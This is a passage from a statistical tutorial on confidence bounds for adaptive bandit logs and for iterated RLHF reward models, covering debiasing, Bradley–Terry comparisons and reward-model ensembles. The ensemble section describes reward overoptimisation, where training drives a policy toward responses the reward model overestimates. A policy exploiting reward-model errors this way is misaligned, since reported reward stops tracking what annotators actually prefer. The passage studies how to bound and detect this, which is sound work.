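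Analysts can often get a β below 7.22 by using the determinant of the actual V. If all 1,000 responses have the same features, of length 1, the log-determinant is 6.9 and β is 3.59. The simplified formula in *Improved Algorithms* replaces the determinant with a cruder bound and gives a β of 9.95, which requires about 1.9 times as much data as a β of 7.22 for the same penalty.

The 5.19 from a fixed design is not safe to use on a bandit log. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report that several earlier papers on linear bandits made a mistake of this kind by overlooking that later actions depend on earlier rewards.

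### Whether the dimension factor is avoidable

With a fixed design and a short list of options, an analyst can split α among the options instead of covering every direction. For ten features, this keeps β below 5.19 for up to about 35,000 options. This approach fails in general for adaptive logs, because adaptive collection can require a larger β even for one direction chosen in advance.

*A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (Lattimore, 2023) gives the proof. In a version with ten features, nine follow a fixed schedule and the sampling rule sets the tenth. With equal probability, either all ten coefficients are zero, or the tenth is 1 and the other nine are drawn from a normal distribution. In each round, the rule uses the past data to estimate what the nine features would contribute in the second case, and sets the tenth feature to cancel that contribution.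 Both cases then predict a reward of zero, so the data never make one case more likely than the other. The best estimate of the tenth coefficient therefore remains ½, an error of ½ in either case.

Meanwhile, the effective number of observations in that direction keeps growing, reaching about 35 on average after 1,000 rounds with ρ = 1. The root-mean-square error of the best possible estimator is therefore 2.94 times u(φ). Under a fixed design, it is about 1 times u(φ), and a multiplier of 2.45 is enough for 95% coverage.

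In general, the ratio of the squared error to u(φ)² grows like d ln(n/d), which matches the self-normalised bound up to a constant. The accounting in the previous section therefore depends on the order of the steps. If we allow for adaptivity first, the dimension factor already appears for a single direction, and covering the other directions adds little.

Lattimore proved the result in continuous time and tested it in discrete time by simulation. In runs of 100,000 rounds with two features whose true coefficients were zero, the ridge estimates of the adaptive coefficient clustered around 1. The continuous-time formula gives only about 11.5 effective observations in that coefficient's direction, so an error of 1 is about 3.4 times u(φ). The self-normalised β is about 4.5, which is large enough to cover this error. According to *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*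 (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026), Khamaru and co-authors have since proved a discrete-time version for a fixed number of features.

The lower bound also helps in judging other published bounds. In one dimension, β can grow as slowly as √(log log n), but that rate is impossible in general with two or more adaptive features. Lattimore identifies two papers that claimed such a rate, one of them his own, and traces both claims to errors in the proofs.

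Kernel models extend linear models to curved reward functions by using an unlimited number of features. The largest possible log-determinant, called the information gain, replaces d ln(1 + n/(dρ)) and can grow like a power of n. Hu and Simchi-Levi construct a kernel and a discrete-time sampling rule for which a β of this size is necessary, even at one point chosen in advance. It is still an open question whether the widely used Matérn and squared exponential kernels also require a β of this size.

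These are worst cases over sampling rules, and the bounds can be much narrower for some logs. If each of ten options has its own feature, the data on one option do not affect the estimate for another. The analyst can then use a separate one-dimensional mixture for each option at level α/10, which gives β = 3.90 after 100 pulls of each and is still valid at all times.

A team that controls data collection can also separate sampling from estimation. Hu and Simchi-Levi describe 2026 work by Takeno and colleagues that does this by data thinning, for normal noise. In one version, which requires a known noise variance, the team generates random noise with the same variance as the reward noise, adds it to the copy of the reward passed to the sampling algorithm, and subtracts it from the copy used for estimation. The errors in the two copies are then independent, so the design can be treated as fixed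 when estimating from the second copy. The noise in that copy has √2 times the original standard deviation, which raises β for one direction from 2.45 to 3.46.

### Debiased estimators

Large-sample methods can recover narrow intervals from an existing log if the sampling was regular enough. The classic condition, due to Lai and Wei, is stability, which means that the information matrix approaches a non-random sequence of matrices as data accumulate. The ordinary least squares estimate is then approximately normal, and an analyst can use β = 1.645 for one direction at a planned date.

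The least-squares estimate may not approach a normal distribution when two arms are equally good. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) traces this to a lack of stability. In its 5,000 simulated runs of an ε-greedy algorithm, each with 1,000 rounds and ε = 0.1, the distribution of an arm's share of the pulls had two peaks. A team that still has its sampling code can check for instability by simulating the algorithm many times under plausible rewards and comparing the information matrices across runs.

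Their remedy, *online debiasing*, does not require stability. It starts from the least squares estimate θ̂ and adds a weighted sum of the residuals:

θ̂ + G^(−1/2) Σ w(i)(r(i) − φ(i)·θ̂), where G = Σ φ(i)φ(i)ᵀ.

The weight vectors w(i) are predictable. Substituting the linear model splits the remaining error into

(I − G^(−1/2) Σ w(i)φ(i)ᵀ)(θ̂ − θ) + G^(−1/2) Σ w(i)ε(i).

The first part is bias, which is small when Σ w(i)φ(i)ᵀ is close to G^(1/2). The second part contains Σ w(i)ε(i), which is a martingale because the weights are predictable, whereas least-squares weights depend on the whole log. Each w(i) has a closed-form expression that balances bias against variance.

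Deshpande and colleagues' earlier method set the weights using a single number for the worst-measured direction. The newer version uses the structure of G, so directions with more data get narrower intervals. Khamaru and colleagues show that its accuracy is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for each problem. This is consistent with Lattimore's lower bound, since the method does not remove the loss of accuracy from adaptivity where sampling is irregular.

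The guarantee also requires the information in every direction to grow without limit, and faster than the logarithm of the information in the best-measured direction. It holds in large samples, for a fixed number of features and at a single sample size chosen in advance. These intervals therefore suit a single planned decision among a few options. Otherwise, the ellipsoid is safer.

### A box in place of the ellipsoid

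An ellipsoid limits the overall length of the estimation error. Li and colleagues consider other shapes for logs with a fixed design. They multiply the error by G^(1/2), which puts all directions on the same scale, and limit its ℓp norm. The choice p = 2 gives an ellipsoid, and p = ∞ gives a box, which limits each rescaled coordinate separately. The penalty for the box is

√(2 ln(d/α)) × (the sum of the absolute coordinates of G^(−1/2)φ).

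For policies, φ is again the average feature vector. When each combination of context and action has its own feature, the box gives the rule of Rashidinejad and colleagues, which penalizes each combination separately based on how often it appears in the data.

Li and colleagues define classes of problems by bounding an ℓq norm of the best policy's rescaled features. They prove that the box achieves the best possible worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors, on every such class. No other p does so on all of them. With d = 10 and α = 0.05, however, the box's penalty ranges from 3.26 to 10.3 times the usual norm, depending on the direction, while the ellipsoid's is always 5.19 times that norm. The box's penalty is smaller for options whose rescaled features are concentrated in one or two coordinates and larger when they are spread over many.

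The proof assumes fixed features, so the box's formula is not valid for an adaptive log. In the exception described earlier, where each option has its own feature, a box-shaped counterpart is valid at all times.

### When the rewards are not linear

All these bounds assume that some θ makes the mean reward exactly θ·φ. If none does, the estimate converges to the best linear fit for the responses in the log, and the ellipsoid shrinks around those coefficients. The bound can then be far too high for an option unlike the logged responses.

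Suppose users approve or reject responses, and the approval rate for a response of length x is x(1 − x). It peaks at 0.25 for x = 0.5 and falls to zero at x = 1. The logged lengths are evenly spread between 0 and 0.5, and the model uses the features (1, x). The team must choose between lengths 0.5 and 1. With σ = ½, ρ = 1, B = 1 and α = 0.05, and the estimates at their noise-free values, the lower bounds are:

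| Responses in the log | Length 0.5 (true value 0.25) | Length 1 (true value 0) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.035 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.226 | 0.367 | 1 |

More data makes the decision worse because the penalty on the unfamiliar length shrinks while the error in the estimate does not. The penalty is large enough to protect the team at 1,000 responses but not at 10,000.

If the team knows that the mean reward is within ε of some linear function for every option, it can correct the bound. The misfit adds at most ε√n · u(φ) to the estimation error, and at most ε more at the option itself, so the lower bound becomes

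φ·θ̂ − (β + ε√n) · u(φ) − ε.

In the example, ε = 0.125 is enough. At 10,000 responses the bounds fall to −0.149 and −0.417, and the rule again chooses length 0.5. Both bounds are too low to be useful as estimates, and collecting more data of the same kind will not reduce the penalty to zero.

Residuals can reveal the curvature. If we divide the 10,000 responses into five equal ranges of length, the average residuals are about −0.02, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.02, with standard errors of up to 0.01. Adding x² to the regression is a more sensitive check, and here the coefficient on x² would be about five standard errors below zero.

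Those standard errors assume a fixed design. For an adaptive log, the team can add the new feature and compute the ellipsoid for the larger model. If the original model is correct, the extra coefficient is zero, and the probability that its interval ever excludes zero is at most α. This check is less sensitive and would typically miss the curvature at 10,000 responses.

Residuals measure the misfit only where the log has data. In this example, it is at most 0.04 among the logged lengths but 0.54 at length 1. Before adopting an option with unfamiliar features, the team should collect a few labels on it. If the model's predicted approval rate of 0.54 at length 1 were right, ten rejections in a row would have a probability of about 0.0004.

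## Setting the penalty across rounds of RLHF

The penalty for a linear reward model relies on observing the rewards directly. In RLHF, annotators only say which of two responses is better, and the policy that generated those responses was trained on earlier comparisons.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) describes the usual cycle. In each round, developers add the new labels to the earlier ones and fit the next reward model to all of them. Policy training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model before RLHF. This KL penalty is a fixed weight times the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities over the new policy's responses.

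*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers of Claude and Llama 2 typically repeated this cycle weekly. The Llama 2 team started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons, kept using them throughout, and added about 1.4 million of its own.

### From comparisons to a penalty

The Bradley–Terry model turns rewards into preferences. It assumes that an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability

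s(r(a) − r(b)), where s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

A reward gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% of labels favour the better response, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%. With a linear reward θ·φ, the gap is θ·x, where x = φ(a) − φ(b) is the difference between the two responses' features. If y is 1 when the annotator prefers a and 0 otherwise, the log-likelihood is

Σ [ y ln s(θ·x) + (1 − y) ln(1 − s(θ·x)) ].

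The estimate θ̂ maximises this over all θ of length at most B. The information matrix is V = ρI + Σ xxᵀ as before, except that x is now a feature difference.

Because comparisons measure only differences, they may say nothing about the reward of a single response. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so no number of comparisons will reveal the first coefficient, and as ρ shrinks, the uncertainty about either response's own reward grows without limit. The uncertainty about the gap between them stays small. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector ν from all features. If φ̄(π) is policy π's average feature vector, their pessimistic score is

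θ̂·(φ̄(π) − ν) − β · u(φ̄(π) − ν),

where u is the norm under the inverse of V, as in the previous section. A natural choice for ν is the reference policy's average features. The reference policy then scores exactly zero with no penalty, so if the bounds hold, the policy with the highest score is at least as good as the reference.

For a fixed dataset, Zhu and colleagues show that the bound holds with

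β = C √( (d + ln(1/α))/γ² + ρB² ),

where γ is a curvature constant explained below. C is an unspecified constant, so the formula gives the rate but not a number that a team could use. They also construct a problem with four actions on which the greedy rule loses at least 0.1 on average however many comparisons it has, while the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks like 1/√n.

The theorem assumes fixed, known features, a reward that is exactly linear in them, and prompts and responses drawn in advance from fixed distributions. Xiong and colleagues use the same estimator for a fixed dataset and add the KL regularization term to the objective. For repeated rounds, they use a different method that allows the policies generating the responses to depend on all earlier labels.

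### Where the dependence enters

Zhu and colleagues prove their bound conditional on the list of compared pairs, which is harmless if the list was fixed before any labels arrived. Across rounds, however, the list contains information about the labels. If a team compares A with B in round one and the winner with C in round two, a list of A–B and A–C shows that A won the first comparison. The first label is then certain given the list, but the proof assumes that A wins with probability s(r(A) − r(B)).

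An RLHF log has the same problem, though it is harder to see. If annotators happened to favour long answers in round one, the policy writes longer answers in round two, so the features of round-two responses depend partly on the noise in round-one labels.

A fixed-dataset bound is valid when it is computed from a single round alone. This is because once the earlier rounds are over, the policy and the distribution of pairs it generates are fixed, and the new labels are independent of each other given those pairs.

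One can also choose comparisons actively without creating any dependence. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair whose feature difference has the largest u, because the data cover that difference worst. This choice depends on the features of past comparisons but not on their labels. If the candidate responses also come from a policy that has not been updated, the design is still fixed, and the fixed-dataset bound holds on the pooled data. The bound stops holding once the labels influence which responses are available or which of them are chosen for comparison.

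### The curvature constant

The function s converts the reward gap between two responses into the probability that an annotator prefers one of them, and it is nearly flat when preferences are lopsided. If 99% of annotators prefer one response, a moderate change in the reward gap hardly changes the labels, so the gap is hard to estimate from the labels.

To see how this enters the penalty, let S = Σ xε, where ε is each label minus its true probability. At the maximum of the likelihood, if it lies inside the allowed region,

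Σ ( s(θ̂·x) − s(θ·x) ) x = S.

Each difference in brackets equals (θ̂ − θ)·x times the slope of s somewhere between the two gaps. Let γ be the smallest slope over all gaps possible under the model. If we take the inner product of both sides with θ̂ − θ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, we find that the estimation error in the norm of V is at most √(SᵀV⁻¹S)/γ, plus a ridge term.

The self-normalised bound of the previous section controls S at every sample size and under any predictable choice of comparisons. Labels of 0 and 1 have a noise scale of at most ½, so the multiplier becomes

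β = (1/(2γ)) · √( 2 ln(1/α) + ln(det V/ρᵈ) ) + 2√ρ · B.

This gives a confidence sequence for repeated rounds with explicit constants. Its weakness is the factor 1/γ. The slope at a gap where a share p of annotators agree is p(1 − p), so it falls quickly:

| Reward gap | Share who agree | Slope | Growth in β if this is the largest gap allowed | Growth in the real uncertainty if every comparison has this gap |
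|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.19 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.0099 | 25 | 5 |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.0010 | 250 | 16 |

The last two columns differ because labels from lopsided comparisons are also less noisy, which the worst-case bound does not account for. The bound also includes the full factor even if only one possible pair of responses could have such a gap and every logged comparison was close to even.

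The gap can be as large as 2LB, where L limits the length of the features and B the length of θ, because two feature vectors of length L can differ by 2L. Zhu and colleagues use 2LB in their later theorem on rankings split into pairs, but their pairwise result takes the slope at a gap of LB. Xiong and colleagues also use LB. With L = 1 and B = 2, this smaller gap would make the noise part of β about six times too small.

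Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, avoid the worst-case slope by working with the likelihood directly. They average the likelihood ratio of θ′ against the true θ over many values of θ′, which gives a test martingale as in the method of mixtures. The resulting confidence set contains every θ whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum. For comparisons with feature differences of length at most 1, θ belongs to the set after N comparisons if

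log-likelihood at θ̂ − log-likelihood at θ ≤ ln(1/α) + d ln( e·B(B + 2)N/d ),

provided that the expression inside the last logarithm is at least e. Earlier confidence sets of this kind for binary labels had a radius that grew with a power of B. Here B appears only inside a logarithm. Finding the lower bound for a policy means minimising its reward over the set, which is a convex problem.

Lee and colleagues also give an ellipsoid for analysts who want a closed formula. It replaces V with a matrix that weights each comparison by the slope at its *estimated* gap, but it brings back a factor of √(1 + B).

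The next table compares these bounds for ten features, 10,000 comparisons, α = 0.05 and B = 4. It assumes that feature differences have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions, and that in every logged comparison the two responses were about equally likely to be preferred. The penalty is for a response whose features differ from the reference's by a vector of length 1, so its reward advantage over the reference can't exceed 4.

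| Bound | β | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of ¼ assumed everywhere (not valid in general) | 17 | 0.55 |
| Likelihood-ratio set | about 30 | about 0.95 |
| Ellipsoid with local slopes | 67 | 2.1 |
| Worst-case slope | 245 | 7.8 |

The first and last rows omit the ridge term. The worst-case bound is useless here because its penalty is almost twice the largest possible advantage. The likelihood-ratio set gives a penalty less than twice the ideal figure and is valid without assuming that preferences are even. It is clearly the best valid choice for a team that can solve a small convex problem for each candidate policy.

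### Five rounds of 2,000 comparisons

Suppose a team plans five rounds of 2,000 comparisons with ten features and wants all its bounds to hold simultaneously with 95% probability. The team could consider three procedures.

The team can reuse the fixed-dataset bound by pooling all the labels and treating the comparisons as if they had been fixed in advance. The bound then has no guarantee after round one.

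In each round, the team computes a new bound from only the latest 2,000 labels, with an error level of 0.01 for that round. The fixed-design formula from the previous section then gives a penalty of √(10 + 2√(10 ln 100) + 2 ln 100)/√2,000.

*One confidence sequence on the pooled data.* After N comparisons the penalty is √(10 ln(1 + N/10) + 2 ln 20)/√N.

| Round | Comparisons so far | Fixed-dataset bound on pooled data (no guarantee after round one) | Fresh data only | Pooled confidence sequence |
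|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.116 | 0.128 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 0.067 | 0.128 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0.058 | 0.128 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.052 | 0.128 | 0.087 |

Pooling data across rounds gives a larger penalty than using only fresh data in round one, the same penalty in round two, and a smaller one from round three. By round five, the pooled penalty is about a third smaller than the fresh-data penalty and two thirds larger than the penalty with no guarantee.

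These figures use a noise scale of 1, a ridge weight of 1 and no ridge term, and they assume that each round covers all ten directions equally. They leave out the curvature constant, which multiplies all three columns equally. Multiplying the figures by √10, because each direction gets a tenth of the information, and by 1/(2γ), which is 2 when preferences are close to even, converts them to reward units for a difference of length 1. In these units, the pooled penalty falls from 1.09 in round one to 0.55 in round five, compared with 0.81 for fresh data. In round five, a response therefore needs a predicted preference of about 63% over the reference before its pooled lower bound exceeds zero, compared with 69% using fresh data.

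The team can get a penalty close to the smaller of the two valid columns in every round by splitting α once. The first round's comparisons were chosen without using any labels, so a fixed-dataset bound is valid for that round. If the team gives that bound an error level of 0.01 and the pooled confidence sequence the remaining 0.04, the five penalties are 0.128, 0.129, 0.108, 0.096 and 0.087.

Equal coverage is the least realistic of the simplifications. The policy's responses to a prompt tend to become more alike during training, which makes the feature differences between them shorter. If the differences in round five were half as long as in earlier rounds, each comparison would provide a quarter of the information. The fresh-data penalty would double to 0.256, while the pooled one would rise only to 0.093, because the pooled data still include the more varied comparisons from the early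 rounds.

With the pooled sequence, the team can also stop mid-round or add a sixth round, which the five fresh bounds do not allow.

### Exploring and releasing with one confidence set

A confidence set for θ gives simultaneous lower and upper bounds on every policy's value, so a team can use both without dividing α again. The team can use the lower bounds to choose which policy to release and the upper bounds to see where more comparisons might change that choice.

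Suppose two candidate policies have these estimated advantages over the reference after five rounds, with β = 17.3 as in the first row of the earlier table. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Effective observations | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,870 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| B | 300 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.7 |

The team releases A because B might be worse than the reference. But B might be better than A, so the next comparisons should include B's responses. If these comparisons raise B's effective observations to 2,000 and its estimate to 1.2, its lower bound becomes about 0.8 and the team switches to B. The team chose those comparisons based on earlier labels, which would invalidate a bound that assumes a fixed dataset but not a confidence sequence.

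Xiong and colleagues' iterative method divides the work similarly. In each round, they train a *main agent* on the current estimate with no penalty, and an *enhancer* writes the second response in every pair. If the initial dataset already covers the best policy well, the reference policy can serve as the enhancer. Otherwise, the enhancer is the policy whose features differ most from the main agent's in directions the data cover poorly, within a limit on the KL divergence between the two. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set of policies within this limit contains the best policy in all T rounds. The limit's β contains ln(T/α), so T has to be fixed beforehand.

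The theorem guarantees that at least one round's main agent will be close to optimal, but the team needs a separate validation set to find out which one. The number of rounds, T, must be about d ln T, which is about 36 for ten features. For an error of 0.1 with a slope of ¼, the required batch size is 16,000 comparisons, up to a constant. A team with five rounds of 2,000 comparisons falls far short of these requirements, though it can still use the confidence set to decide what to compare.

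Nobody can compute the enhancer exactly for a large model. According to Xiong and colleagues, the Claude developers paired responses from checkpoints at different stages of training, and the Llama 2 developers also varied the sampling temperature. Both methods make the two responses differ more, but not specifically in the directions in which the reward is uncertain.

Methods that add an exploration bonus can also fail to explore. Li and colleagues study a family of methods that train the reward model both to fit the labels and to maximise the best achievable KL-regularised reward. They prove that with the usual KL penalty, these methods produce the same policies as training without the bonus. A team that relies on a bonus should therefore check that it favours responses that are rare in the data.

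### The case for greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, argue that neither optimism nor pessimism is needed once the objective includes a KL regularization term. In their online algorithm, one response in each pair comes from the policy that is optimal for the current estimate, and the other from the reference policy. Total regret, the sum over T rounds of each policy's shortfall from the best one, then grows only like ln T. For a fixed dataset that covers the best policy, they find that greedy learning comes within ε of the optimum with a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, rather than the usual 1/ε².

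The four-action example in which greedy learning always fails does not seem to contradict this, because that example has no KL penalty. A rule that takes the highest estimate can switch completely from one response to another because of a tiny error. With the KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(ηr), where 1/η is the KL weight, so a small error shifts the probabilities only slightly.

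With two responses, if the estimated reward gap is wrong by e, the loss in the regularised objective is at most ηe²/8. For η = 10 and an error of 0.1, that is 0.0125. Choosing the response with the highest estimated reward can lose the full 0.1.

The other part of the argument is that the data cover the responses an optimal policy would often produce. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an optimal policy makes any response at most exp(η) times as likely as the reference does. Half of all responses come from the reference, so any response is at most 2exp(η) times as likely under the optimal policy as under the distribution that generated the data.

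The factor exp(η) also appears in the regret bound and can be enormous. Xiong and colleagues use a KL weight of 0.1 in their experiments, which would make exp(η) about 22,000 if rewards ranged from 0 to 1. They also note that the KL divergence from the starting model could exceed 25 in Anthropic's early work. On the same reward scale, an optimal policy that far from the reference requires η above 25, which makes exp(η) more than 70 billion. Similarly, Li and colleagues cite a result that, without deliberate exploration, the number of samples needed can be exponential in the inverse of the KL weight.

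An explicit bonus appears to remove the exp(η) factor. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the greedy paper, proves regret of order ln T for an optimistic algorithm. With the usual KL penalty, its bound grows in proportion to η. The comparison is rough, because the exp(η) theorem covers more general preferences than the Bradley–Terry model and both results hide constants. The bonus also requires solving an optimisation problem for the uncertainty in every round, which a second algorithm in the same paper avoids.

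So the greedy argument is strongest when the policy stays close to the reference. Even then, it concerns the policies' average quality over the rounds, and doesn't help a team that has to report a lower bound on the value of one policy.

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has a very large number of equally likely responses, all with a true reward of 0.5, and that the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 0.1. With η = 10, the greedy policy puts more weight on responses whose rewards are overestimated. Its average estimated reward is 0.5 + η × 0.1² = 0.60, but its true average is 0.50. The policy is nearly as good as the best one, since it loses only 0.05 in the regularised objective. However, its reported value is 0.10 too high, and the error always has the same sign. The regret theorem doesn't specify how much the team should subtract.

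A team can collect data and train the policy greedily and still compute a confidence bound before release. The confidence sequence remains valid on greedily collected data because each pair is fixed before its label arrives.

### Ensembles and other substitutes

The reward model in a real system is a neural network, so there is no matrix V to invert. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues called uncertainty estimation for general networks an open problem. Developers often train several reward models and use the disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty.

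*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that policies trained against conservative combinations of several reward models suffer much less from overoptimisation, where the estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. The experiments collected all the human feedback at the start and never updated the reward models, so they don't cover repeated rounds. One of the combinations, as Xiong and colleagues describe it, subtracts a multiple of the variance across five models from their mean. Where the models' disagreement reflects estimation error, the variance shrinks like 1/n but the error shrinks like 1/√n, so a penalty with any fixed multiple eventually becomes too small to match a confidence bound.

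*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) takes the minimum instead, and saves computation by giving each model its own final layer on a shared network. The minimum is a more reliable lower bound when the models' errors are more independent. If each of five models is equally likely to be too high or too low for a given response, and their errors are independent, the probability that all five are too high is 1/32 (about 3%). If the errors are normal, this probability rises to 17% at a correlation of 0.5 and about 35% at 0.9. Models trained on the same labels with a shared network probably have highly correlated errors, and disagreement among them can't reveal a mistake they all make.

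Even the 3% figure applies only to one response chosen in advance. A policy that searches through 100 responses would find about three whose minimum is too high, and training would push it towards them.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains each ensemble member on a separate part of the data, which removes the shared label noise. It trains policies directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and favours responses to which all members give a reasonable probability. The paper proves a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover one good policy, but only for finitely many prompts and responses, with all responses drawn from one fixed distribution. Splitting also leaves each member with less data. With five equal parts, each member's standard error is √5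 times the full-data one, so the minimum lies on average about 2.6 full-data standard errors below the mean.

Ensembles also take up memory, since all the members must be available during training. For this reason, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for uncertainty estimates that work with a single trained reward model.

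Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace the ensemble with a penalty on responses that lie far from the starting model's typical responses in a space that the reward model has learned. They prove that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that space. They also convert the distance into a p-value and flag responses whose p-value is below a threshold such as 0.01. This calculation assumes that typical responses follow a normal distribution in the learned space. The p-value measures how unusual a response is, not the probability that its reward is overestimated, so the 0.01 threshold does not correspond to α.

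All of these methods may produce better policies, and that may be enough for choosing a policy. But none of them gives a team running repeated rounds a lower bound with a known error level.

### What goes wrong with large models

The confidence sequence requires features that were fixed before the labels arrived. Zhu and colleagues hold the features fixed to simplify the theory, but note that in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained with RLHF, they could change while the reward model was being trained. In an extreme case, a network could learn a feature that memorises which of the 2,000 logged responses won. The regression would give this feature a large coefficient, estimated from plenty of data, but the feature would be useless for new responses.

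If developers relearn the features every round, pooling data across rounds is no longer justified. The coefficients of the old features have no fixed relation to those of the new ones, and the new features depend on labels that the pooled bound would reuse. The fresh-data bound remains valid if the features for round t are learned only from earlier rounds. It may therefore be the only valid bound, even though it was worse from round three onward in the table. Alternatively, developers can freeze one set of features for the bound and let the training features change, but the frozen set may describe later responses poorly.

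Changes in how annotators label also affect pooling. Suppose the coefficient on some feature is 1 for four rounds and drops to 0 in the fifth because the team rewrote its labelling instructions. The pooled estimate is then about 0.8. In the earlier example, the penalty for a difference of length 1 was 0.55, so the lower bound is 0.25 although the true value is now 0. A bound computed from round five alone would be centred near 0. Even without a change over time, one annotator with a lasting preference for a certain style may label hundreds of pairs. Those labels then share an error that the model treats as independent noise, so it overstates the effective number of observations.

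If the reward isn't linear in the features, the bound becomes more misleading as data accumulates, as described in the previous section. RLHF makes this worse, because training moves the policy towards responses whose reward the model overestimates. The Bradley–Terry model may also be wrong. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can reproduce their choices.

For the release decision, a team can avoid most of these difficulties by measuring the new policy directly. After training, it freezes the policy, samples one response from it and one from the current policy for each of 2,000 new prompts, and asks annotators which they prefer. The win rate is an ordinary average of numbers between 0 and 1. With an error level of 0.01 for each of five planned releases, Hoeffding's penalty is 0.034, so an observed win rate above 53.4% lets the team conclude that annotators prefer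 the new policy. This test needs no features, curvature constant or reward model. If the team wants to stop collecting labels as soon as the result is clear, it can use a betting confidence sequence instead of Hoeffding's bound.

The test result applies only to the policy the team froze, the prompts it sampled and the annotators it employed that week. The team still needs the reward model and its penalty for training, because the test doesn't identify which responses to favour. Once the team has made its decision, it can add the labels to the training data for the next round.
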